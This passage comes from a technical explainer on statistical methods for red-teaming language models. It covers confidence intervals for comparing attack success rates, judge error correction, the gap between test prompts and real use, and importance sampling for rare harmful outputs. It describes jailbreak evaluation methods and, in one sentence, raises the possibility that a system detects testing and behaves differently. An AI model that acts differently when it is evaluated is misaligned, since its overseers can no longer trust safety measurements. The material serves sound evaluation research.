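A p-value doesn't show how much safer one model is. Robert Newcombe's interval of 1998 does, and it needs only the Wilson interval for each model. If these run from l_A to u_A and from l_B to u_B, and d is the observed gap x̄_B − x̄_A, the limits are

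lower = d − √((x̄_B − l_B)² + (u_A − x̄_A)²)

upper = d + √((u_B − x̄_B)² + (x̄_A − l_A)²)

In the example, the Wilson intervals are 0% to 3.7% for A and 2.2% to 11.2% for B. For the difference in failure rates (B minus A), the lower limit is 5 − √(2.8² + 3.7²), or 0.3 percentage points, and the upper limit is 11.2 points. Although A had no failures, it still adds uncertainty to the difference, because the upper limit of its Wilson interval is above zero.

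The method also gives a sensible answer for 10 failures in 1,000 for the old model and 0 in 50 for the new one. The new model's failure rate could be anywhere from 1.8 percentage points lower to 6.1 points higher than the old one's, so these results don't show which model is safer.

A Bayesian comparison starts with a separate prior for each model. With uniform priors, the posterior distributions for the example are Beta(1, 101) for A and Beta(6, 96) for B. The tester draws a few thousand pairs of rates from them, subtracts A's rate from B's in each pair, and takes the middle 95% of the differences. The share of pairs in which B's rate is higher estimates the probability that B is the less safe model, which is 98.6% here. Bowyer and colleagues consider this probability a major advantage because a p-value doesn't provide it.

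A 1969 result by Altham links this method to Fisher's test. It replaces the uniform priors with one imaginary failure for A and one imaginary clean trial for B. Both count against the observed difference. The posterior probability that A is the less safe model is then 2.97%, exactly Fisher's one-sided p-value, compared with 1.4% under uniform priors.

### What the comparison simulation shows

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models, drawing both true failure rates uniformly between 0 and 1. With few questions, intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true difference far too rarely. Using the t multiple improved coverage, but in the smallest samples it made the intervals wider than 1, which is too wide to be useful. The Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage at all four sample sizes.

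They also tested intervals for the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the other's. For rare failures, the ratio of the odds of failure nearly equals the ratio of the failure rates. Intervals derived from Fisher's test always reached the stated coverage but were too wide, and with 100 questions 1.9% of them were infinitely wide. Infinitely wide intervals would be much more common in red-teaming. If the model in the denominator has a failure rate of 1%, it has no failures in 37% of 100-trial tests, and the interval then has no upper limit.

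Both models answered the same number of questions, so the simulation could not show Welch's t-test at its worst. The lowest fixed failure rate was 5%, as in the single-model simulation, so these results are also weak evidence about rarer failures.

### Two models on the same prompts

When both models face the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt. Miller recommends this because some prompts are harder for both models, and subtracting the paired scores removes that shared variation. If the two models' scores are free of sampling noise and have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. In Miller's worked example, it falls from 1/6 to 1/12.

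 (Miller prints 1/9 for the final figure, a reduction of only a third, apparently by mistake.)

For rare failures, the standard paired method is McNemar's test. It ignores prompts on which both models fail or both resist, because they show no difference between the models. If the models are equally safe, each remaining prompt is equally likely to have made either model fail, like a fair coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction, in that many tosses.

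| Both fail | Only the old model fails | Only the new model fails | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 0.109 |
| 0 | 9 | 3 | 0.146 |

All three rows have the same failure rates, 1.8% and 0.6%, and Fisher's test, which ignores the pairing, gives a p-value of 0.14 for each. Pairing helps only if the models tend to fail on the same prompts. McNemar's test can't be calculated from the two rates alone, so developers should also publish the number of prompts on which only one model failed.

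The result depends on the few prompts where the two models differ. If they differ on five, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, whether the test set has 50 prompts or 50,000. A result that is significant at the 0.05 level requires at least six differences, and if there are exactly six, all must favor the same model.

Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, advise against the exact McNemar test because it is so conservative. They calculated error rates for 9,595 combinations of sample size (10 to 100 pairs), success rate and correlation. At a nominal 5%, the exact test's error rate averaged 2.0%. A mid-P version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value, averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The normal approximation exceeded 5% in 29% of combinations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. *TRIAGE*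 (2026), a guide to reporting clinical AI models, notes that testers often prefer the mid-P version in small and moderate samples.

The mid-P version is a reasonable choice for most comparisons, but it doesn't guarantee a false positive rate of 5% or less. If the models differ on five prompts and all five favour the new one, the mid-P value is 0.031, although two equally safe models would split five such prompts all one way, in either direction, 6.25% of the time. The test's average error rate stays low because in many comparisons the models differ on too few prompts for any result to be significant. A developer who wants to publish a claim that the new model is safer has good reason to use the exact test.

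Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired answers from two models, with a mostly positive correlation between them. When there were few questions, all the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference had poor coverage. They recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the correlation, and consider two separate posteriors a simpler, acceptable substitute. But when they fixed both models at the same rate, the paired interval based on the central limit theorem had about the same coverage as the Bayesian one. This is consistent with skewness cancelling between equal groups.

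Pairing can also reduce the number of answers that need scoring. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring What Matters* that if two versions of a model give the same answer to a prompt, the answer's score cancels out of the difference between them. The answer therefore doesn't need scoring, though the prompt still counts as a trial. For two small models, each compared with its updated version, this removed 56% and 90% of the answers left to score after duplicates were removed.

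### How many trials does a comparison need?

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real difference of a given size. For two equal groups, the number of trials per model is approximately

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

where z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and z_β is 0.842 for 80% power. To distinguish a failure rate of 1% from 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 trials per model, the figure that Kaur reports. A two-sided test needs about 4,670. By a standard correction, a one-sided Fisher's test needs about 4,100.

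When failures are rare, detecting that one model fails half as often as another requires enough trials to expect about 37 failures from the worse model, however low its failure rate. Rarer failures therefore require more trials. Distinguishing a 0.1% failure rate from 0.05% takes about 37,000 trials per model.

Kaur simulated the power of eight existing test suites to distinguish 1% from 0.5%, and none came close to 80%.

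| Suite | Prompts | Power |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% |
| SafetyBench (Chinese subset) | 2,100 | 59.3% |

Half of the suites had enough prompts to detect a drop in the failure rate from 8% to 4%. Like Kaur's clean-run figures, this result assumes independent prompts and depends only on each suite's size. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, so it doesn't measure successful attacks.

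Comparing two models takes far more data than setting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Zero failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts is enough to claim a failure rate below 1%. But if a developer halves a model's true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a comparison using AdvBench will fail to detect the improvement more than three times out of four. Finding "no significant difference" with a suite of this size is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

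Pairing can considerably reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, the new model fails only on prompts where the old one also fails, so whenever their results differ, only the old model has failed. Five such prompts are enough for a significant result in a one-sided exact McNemar test at the 5% level. If the failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, about 1,350 prompts give an 80% chance of finding at least five, compared with about 3,700 per model without pairing. If the two models never fail on the same prompt, pairing does not reduce the number of prompts needed.

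## Which errors does the interval leave out?

All the methods so far assume that the judge scored every trial correctly and that the test prompts represent the population of interest. If either assumption is wrong, the resulting error can be much larger than the interval, and more trials won't reduce it.

A judge can flag a harmless answer (a false alarm) or pass a harmful one (a missed event). Its sensitivity is the share of real events that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it passes. If the true failure rate is p, the tester observes on average

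observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose a judge has 99% specificity and the model never fails. In 1,000 trials, the judge will flag about 10 answers. The exact interval for 10 in 1,000 is 0.5% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate of zero. With 100,000 trials, the interval would shrink to about 0.94% to 1.06% and still exclude zero.

The table shows the average results for 1,000 trials if the judge also has 90% sensitivity.

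| True failure rate | Real events flagged | False alarms | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 10 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10 | 1.1% |
| 1% | 9 | 9.9 | 1.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 9.5 | 5.5% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that judge errors raise the observed rate when the true rate is low and reduce it when the true rate is high. With this judge, the observed rate is too high whenever the true rate is below 9%. If a developer cut the true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the observed rate would fall by less than half.

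Some judges are far less accurate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one family of attacks on three models with several judges. The success rate was 96.0% when they counted every answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model applied written criteria. Many of the extra successes were probably false alarms. Of 50 answers they read from one model, 31 only translated the request back into English. Still, they point out that a disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is wrong. Finding that out requires independent labels for individual answers.

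### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, the tester can solve the formula for p:

p = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

where the false-alarm rate is 1 − specificity. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. For 19 flagged answers in 1,000, the judge in the table gives (1.9% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or 1.0%.

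The correction can produce a negative failure rate, because it subtracts the average number of false alarms and a particular test may have fewer. For example, six flags in 1,000 answers give an estimate of −0.4%. If the model never fails, this judge flags fewer than ten answers in 46% of such tests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction to count similar comments in peer reviews, sets negative results to zero. This is reasonable for a single estimate, but it would make an average over many models too high. The correction also requires the judge to flag harmful answers more often than harmless ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes.

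Testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have labelled. Suppose the judge raises 2 false alarms on 200 harmless answers. The estimated false-alarm rate is 1%, with an exact interval of 0.1% to 3.6%. If the judge then flags 10 of 1,000 answers in the red-team test, anywhere from none to nearly all of those 10 could be real events.

The tester can account for this uncertainty by combining the extremes. The highest plausible observed rate is 1.8% and the lowest plausible false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If the sensitivity is 90%, these give an upper bound of 1.9% on the failure rate. Each of the two limits is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so the upper bound has at least 95% confidence. The lower bound on the failure rate is zero.

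Lee and colleagues provide a formula that adds the variances from the test and the labelled answers. It gives a similar result, 0% to 1.7%, if the judge caught 90 of 100 answers labelled as harmful. In this example, the 200 labelled harmless answers contribute five times as much variance as the 1,000 trials. Even with unlimited trials, the margin of error would be about 1.5 percentage points.

Lee and colleagues also recommend a small pilot to decide which kind of answer to label more of. When failures are rare, nearly all the labels should go to harmless answers. With this judge and a failure rate of 1%, their formula gives about 33 harmless answers for each harmful one. But estimating the false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take about 9,500 labelled harmless answers, so reading the ten flagged answers is much easier.

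### Reading every flagged answer

Human review of every flagged answer is the best remedy for false alarms when failures are rare, because there are few flags to check. Suppose reviewers find that all ten flags were false alarms. There are then no confirmed events in 1,000 trials, and the upper limit of the two-sided exact interval is 0.37%. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90% to allow for missed events raises the limit to 0.41%, less than a quarter of the 1.9% limit without review.

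Reviewers who read only the flagged responses can't find the successes that the judge missed. In the study of 520 responses described earlier, the human annotator counted 26 successes and one classifier counted 10, so the classifier missed at least 16 of those the annotator found.

Testers could also review a random sample of the unflagged answers, but this is an inefficient way to rule out rare misses. If they review 100 of the 990 unflagged answers and find all 100 harmless, the other 890 could still contain up to 27 missed events at 95% confidence. They would need to read nearly all the unflagged answers to get a bound close to 0.4%.

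A better check is to measure the judge's sensitivity on answers already known to be harmful. If the judge catches 90 of 100, the exact interval for its sensitivity starts at 82%. Using 82% instead of 90% raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.41% to 0.45%. But a strong model produces few harmful answers, so the examples will usually come from weaker models. If the strong model's failures are subtler, the judge may miss more of them.

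The analysis above assumes that the human labels are correct. Lee and colleagues make the same assumption, and also assume that people either agree or settle their disagreements by a fixed procedure.

### Random verdicts

A language model used as a judge can also give different verdicts on the same answer. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how much this randomness changes measured attack success rates. They ran four automated attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and scored the results with two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier. They varied the judge's temperature and how many times it had to classify an answer as harmful before the attack counted as successful.

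When an attack had to receive ten harmful verdicts out of ten to count as successful, instead of a single harmful verdict, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. One attack's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. Repeated judging changed nothing when the judge's temperature was zero. In the most extreme case, with ten verdicts required, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the success rate from 86% to 32%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

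Monteuuis and colleagues had no human labels to show which verdicts were right, so their results don't establish their conclusion that a single verdict overstates success. Requiring ten harmful verdicts out of ten also removes real events. A judge that flags a truly harmful answer 95% of the time will flag it ten times in a row only 60% of the time. Using a single random verdict per answer adds no bias to the observed rate beyond the errors that the judge's sensitivity and specificity already describe.

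The size of the study is also unclear. The main text describes a set of 10 prompts, where one changed verdict shifts the rate by 10 points, but the intervals in the appendix are for 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each. For a success rate of 86%, the Wilson interval is 74% to 93% with 10 prompts and five seeds, and 85% to 87% with 1,000 prompts. Both intervals assume that the seeds are independent. The paper is also inconsistent about temperature. According to the introduction, a higher judge temperature inflates single-verdict success by up to 54 points, but the results section describes a 54-point drop when ten verdicts are required.

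Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's scores easier to reproduce, but the judge can still make the same mistake every time. Zero temperature also doesn't always remove the randomness. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero, the answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

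### When can two success rates be compared?

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if the quantities being estimated are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each measured rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. A significance test doesn't check either condition, because it deals only with random variation in the counts.

The comparison of 392 answers with a single one, described earlier, fails the first condition. So does a study of 17 jailbreak methods on 160 prompts, which gave each jailbreak about 50 tries per prompt but took only one answer per prompt for its plain-prompt baseline. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline scored 31% and the best jailbreak 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain prompts again, took 50 answers to each at a high temperature, and counted a prompt as successful if any answer was. The baseline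 rate rose to 83%. They used a somewhat different judge, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, but repeated sampling probably accounts for much of the jailbreak's apparent advantage.

Some of that 83% may be false alarms, since counting the best of many answers gives the judge more chances to make one. A judge with a 1% false-alarm rate that scores 100 harmless answers separately will flag at least one 63% of the time. In their main test, Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to a Llama 2 model and found no successes. With 100 answers per request, the success rate was 100% when measured by refusal phrases and 50% when measured by the language-model judge. Some of the answers were incoherent or unrelated to the request, though the model may also have given harmful ones.

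A comparison can fail the second condition, valid measurement, even if both models face the same prompts and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give an invented example in which two models both fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two models, their measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. The paper also cites published results in which Claude Haiku had a lower attack success rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge (24% against 40%) but a higher one under a ChatGPT judge (64% against 36%).

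Rare failures make this problem worse. Suppose two models both fail 1% of the time and the judge has 90% sensitivity for both, but its false-alarm rate is 0.5% for model A and 2% for model B. The judge would flag about 1.4% of model A's trials and 2.9% of model B's. With 2,000 trials each, that is about 28 flags against 58, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value well below 0.01. The flag rates really do differ, but only because the judge's false-alarm rate is higher for model B.

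Applying model A's false-alarm rate to both models doesn't solve the problem, because B's corrected rate would still be 2.7%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studied this shortcut with judges that graded exam answers. In simulations with a weak judge, the shared correction could make a comparison worse than using the raw scores. On real biology questions, it ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's errors separately for each model before sharing a correction. Chouldechova and colleagues also want error rates reported for each attack method.

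The prompts can also make a measurement invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that the jailbreak study had labelled as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly allowed for two. Even a perfectly accurate count of answers to such prompts would be a poor measure of how often the model breaks the policy.

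### From test prompts to real use

A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only for the population that its prompts represent. Kaur shows that it places no limit on the failure rate in real use unless the tester assumes some link between the test population and the population of real requests. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of request and never on any other. If that kind makes up 0.01% of the test population, 520 random test prompts will show no failures 95% of the time, and the upper bound will then be 0.57%. But if half of all real requests are of that kind, the model fails half the time in real use.

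A better analysis of the test results can't solve this. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves that any estimate based on random test prompts can be badly wrong when failures depend on something rare in testing and common in use. With the numbers above, the average error in the worst case is at least 12 percentage points, whatever method the tester uses. The proof doesn't show how common such models are, but the situation can be ordinary. Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car that engineers rarely tested in snow but whose owner drives only in a snowy region.

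A tester who can put a limit on how much the two populations differ can still bound the failure rate in use. If no kind of request is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in the test, so the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. This assumes that the model responds to a request the same way in both settings, but a system that can distinguish tests from use can behave differently in each.

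Kaur measured how much two common test sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, differ from 9,089 real queries to chatbots. Prompts within the test sets had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 or 0.19, depending on whether Kaur compared their words or used a neural network's representation of their meaning. Their similarity to the real queries was only about 0.056. By other measures, the two test sets differed from each other about as much as they did from the real queries, so agreement between them doesn't show that either represents real use.

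These figures show that the test sets don't resemble ordinary traffic, as expected for collections of harmful requests. But they don't measure how much the failure rates differ, because two prompts can use different words and be equally easy for a model to refuse. Beyer and colleagues expect the true uncertainty about real-world robustness to be much larger than a binomial interval suggests, but they don't estimate how much larger.

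Kaur's comparison also leaves out attack traffic, which matters most for red-teaming. The real queries came from ordinary use, so a set of harmful requests could differ greatly from them and still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could show whether it does, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

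## How can rates too small for direct sampling be estimated?

If a model fails once in a million requests on average, attackers who send a million requests can expect one success. A red team that tests the same model 100,000 times will see no failures 90% of the time, and its upper bound will then be about 30 times the true rate. The failure count alone is not enough to estimate such a rate, so the methods below add other information, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to words, a score for how close each trial came to failure, or an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

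### Importance sampling

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Anyone who can see these probabilities can multiply the ones for the tokens in an answer to find how likely the model was to give that answer. Importance sampling uses these answer probabilities to estimate the rate of a rare failure from the answers of a modified model that fails often.

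Suppose a model begins its answer to a certain request with "Sure" once in 10,000 times, half of those answers are harmful, and all its other answers are refusals. The true failure rate is then 0.005%. The testers build a modified version that begins with "Sure" half the time and continues exactly like the original. It produces these answers 5,000 times too often, so each one gets a weight of 1/5,000, or 0.0002. In general, the weight of an answer x is

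w(x) = P(x)/Q(x)

where P is its probability under the original model and Q its probability under the modified one. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful answers, divided by the number of samples. In 100 samples, about 25 answers will be harmful, and the estimate is 25 × 0.0002/100, or 0.005%. Direct sampling would need about 670,000 trials for the same precision.

The estimate is correct on average for any modified model that can produce every harmful answer the original can, but it can be far off in a single test.

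### When a few weights dominate

Suppose the original model also begins 2 in 10,000 answers with "Well", and half of those are harmful too. The true failure rate rises to 0.015%. The testers don't know about this opening, and their modified model uses it in only 1 in 1,000 answers, which gives it a weight of 0.2.

| Harmful "Well" answers in 100 samples | Chance | Typical estimate | 95% t-interval |
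|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0.005% | 0.003% to 0.007% |
| One | 5% | 0.2% | −0.2% to 0.6% |

The estimate is usually a third of the true rate and occasionally about 14 times the true rate. These errors cancel on average, but the t-interval contains the true rate in only about 5% of tests. As with ordinary counts, samples that miss the important events give both a low estimate and a narrow interval.

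The effective sample size helps to detect dominant weights. For the harmful answers, it is

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

If 25 answers have equal weights, the effective sample size is 25. Adding one "Well" answer lowers it to 1.05, which shows that nearly the whole estimate depends on that answer. But in the 95% of tests without such an answer, it is still 25, and testers get no warning because it reflects only the weights of answers already drawn.

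### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton (2024) did an early study of this problem with random prompts in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used tiny language models of one to four layers and prompts made of independently chosen tokens, and estimated how often a particular rare token became the model's top choice for the next one. They ran about 4.3 billion prompts for each model and type of prompt to find the true rates, and picked events with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They limited each estimation method to 65,536 runs of the model.

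"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two versions of importance sampling, both of which search for prompts that make the event more likely. It also tests extrapolation from the model's internal activations, which doesn't require observing any failures. The better version of extrapolation splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them into billions of artificial samples. Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat a constant guess, which stood in for direct sampling.

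The published errors are probably smaller than a tester would get in practice. Many of the raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the known true rates of other tokens. Someone testing a new model doesn't have those rates.

They still think extrapolating from activations is useful because importance sampling requires finding failures. Their example is a model that calculates a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

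Real harmful answers are much longer than one token. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for whole answers. It builds many answers in parallel and uses a trained predictor to judge which unfinished ones are likely to end with the property of interest. It copies the promising ones, drops others and tracks each answer's weight. Multiplying the average weights from each step gives an estimate of the property's probability that is correct on average, even if the predictor is poor.

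Zhao and colleagues also provide a way to check the estimate. Its logarithm is too low on average, and they derive a matching quantity that is too high on average. If the two are far apart, the sampling is inaccurate. But calculating the second quantity requires a genuine random sample of the original model's harmful answers. At a failure rate of one in a million, getting one such answer by direct sampling takes about a million attempts.

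Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five open-weight models. They shifted each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common. A larger shift produces more harmful answers but makes the weights more uneven, so they used a tenth of the requests to choose a shift that balanced the two. They also mixed in the original model's token probabilities so that every answer it could give remained possible. An important answer can still be too rare to appear in the sample, as in the "Well" example.

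Across 313 harmful requests, their estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with direct estimates from 10,000. They report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall than direct sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000.

The evidence for much smaller rates is weaker. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples produced no harmful answer, although these are the requests where importance sampling would be most useful. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimate a rate of five in a trillion. No direct test could check this estimate, and it could also be this low because the modified model missed the most common kind of harmful answer.

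Judge errors matter even more at these rates. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests when they sampled 10,000 answers per request, compared with 1.6% when they sampled one. Some of this increase could come from the judge's false alarms, which accumulate as more answers are sampled. Importance sampling doesn't remove these false alarms because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers.

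Each estimate also applies only to the exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase the requests without trying to make them more effective, and the rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For the request with an estimated rate of five in a trillion, the worst of 25 paraphrases had a rate of 0.15%.

The rates of some paraphrases could be used to predict the highest rate among new ones. This was a fairly easy test because the random split put versions of nearly every request in both groups. It doesn't show that the prediction would work for new requests.

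### Extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They measure an "elicitation probability" for each prompt in a small test, which is the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 0.1% will usually look harmless if the tester samples one answer, but it still provides information about the tail. (SABER, by contrast, predicts the effect of more attempts on the same prompts.)

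They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Statistical theory for extreme values suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score follows a nearly straight line in the tail. They fit this line to the ten highest scores:

ln(share of prompts above the score) = a × score + b

Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast for the worst of n prompts, a score of −(ln n + b)/a. (The paper prints the last formula with the wrong sign for b.)

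Two points are enough to show how the line produces forecasts. Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts have a probability p of at least 0.01%, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 have a probability of at least 0.1%. Between these two thresholds, −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The forecasts below assume that each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies it by 0.75 again.

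| Number of prompts | Forecast for the worst prompt | Forecast if the 1-in-1,000 value is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% | 15% |

Changing one measured value from 0.1% to 0.2% nearly triples the forecast for a million prompts. Fitting ten scores makes the forecast less sensitive to such changes, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on the particular test set.

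The method was tested on automatically written requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. To save computation, the tests mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

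They also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the outcome. If this figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method gives no interval to show which forecasts are badly wrong.

In a more realistic test, they sampled 100 or 500 whole answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for keywords. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. These forecasts extended to at most 10,000 prompts and left out substances for which a prompt had already worked at least half the time. The method also needs enough prompts with nonzero measured probabilities, because a prompt that never works has no usable score.

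All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that the tail keeps its shape. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption, and the second can fail even if nobody adapts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always works, for a reason unrelated to why the others work. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of missing all such prompts. The forecast for 100,000 prompts might then be 2.1%, but the true figure is almost certainly 100%. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion would span six.

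### Rising levels of severity

When a failure varies in severity, testers can divide a rare failure into more common steps. If 10% of random prompts reach a mild level, 10% of those reach the next level, and so on, one in a million reaches the sixth. At each level, the testers keep the worst prompts and make small random changes to them, accepting only changes that stay at that level or above. With 1,000 prompts per level, estimating the one-in-a-million rate takes fewer than 6,000 trials.

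Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers. They also measure repetitive answers for the ten open-weight models. The approach needs only a model's answers, so they could also test two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They generate the prompts by turning random numbers into tokens and warn that the resulting rates don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

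An answer's length rises gradually, but a jailbreak may show no partial success before it works. If milder failures don't lead towards severe ones, testers can spend all their trials on the wrong prompts. Prompts within a level are also related to one another, so an interval that treats them as independent will be too narrow.

### Adding up the harmful answers

Nazeri and colleagues propose a lower bound on one prompt's failure rate that needs no confidence level. They search the possible answers token by token, starting with those that look most likely to become harmful. Whenever the scorer marks an unfinished answer as harmful, they add its probability to the total and stop extending it. If they find three separate harmful beginnings with probabilities of four, two and one in a million, the failure rate is at least seven in a million. Further searching can only raise this bound.

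They compared their bounds with exact intervals from direct sampling, allowing each method to generate about 1,000 tokens. The table shows their results at a temperature of 1.0, with the model limited to its ten most likely tokens at each step.

| Model and subject | Lower bound from the search | Exact upper limit from direct sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, explosives | 1 in 44 trillion | 26% |
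| Llama 3.2 3B, explosives | 1 in 2.4 million | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking | 1 in 1.3 billion | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 1 in 55 million | 10.2% |

Direct sampling found no harmful answers, so its lower limits were all zero. With only 1,000 tokens, the upper limits correspond to just 12 to 69 answers. In every row, the range of possible true rates spans at least five orders of magnitude.

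A higher lower bound doesn't mean a model fails more often. For the bank robbery request, the bound was 1.3 in a million at a temperature of 0.4, about 70 times the bound at 1.0. A lower temperature concentrates the probability on fewer answers, which may have made the harmful ones easier to find.

The bound is guaranteed only for what the scorer counts as harmful. In the first three experiments, the scorer marked an answer as harmful as soon as it contained a word from a short list. The proof also requires that later words never change a harmful answer to a harmless one. If a correction at the end of an answer would change a judge's verdict from harmful to harmless, the sum could exceed the rate that the judge would report for complete answers.

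A lower bound can disprove a safety claim. If a developer states that this Llama model fails on the explosives request less than once in ten million answers, the search shows that the claim is false under the same settings and scorer. A lower bound can't confirm the claim, because undiscovered harmful answers could have a total probability as high as that of the unexplored part of the tree. To prove a rate below one in a million this way, the testers would have to find harmless answers with a total probability above 99.9999%, which is impractical because the probability is spread over an enormous number of possible answers.

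### What each method needs

| Method | What testers need | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | Model probabilities and a modified model | The modified model often produces every important kind of failure | Correct on average |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Model probabilities and a trained predictor | The predictor recognises answers likely to become harmful | Correct on average |
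| Tail extrapolation | Model probabilities, or many samples per prompt | New prompts are similar and the tail keeps its shape | None |
| Rising severity levels | Samples and a graded score | Milder failures lead towards severe ones | No interval for a single test |
| Adding up harmful answers | Model probabilities | The scorer never reverses a harmful verdict | Certain lower bound for one prompt |
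| Direct sampling | Samples only | Trials are independent | Upper bound at a stated confidence |

Outside testers who see only a model's answers can't use most of these methods. Developers can use them, but a safety claim needs an upper bound on the failure rate, and direct sampling is the only method in the table that provides one.

Importance sampling could provide an upper bound if the testers knew the largest weight that any harmful answer can have. After n clean samples from the modified model, the 95% upper bound on the original's failure rate would be about 3/n times that weight. In the first example, where every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0002, 100 clean samples would give a bound of six in a million. But the largest weight would have to cover harmful answers the testers had never seen, and overlooking a single opening such as "Well" would make the bound too low. Without knowing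 that weight, testers still need about three million clean trials for a bound of one in a million.
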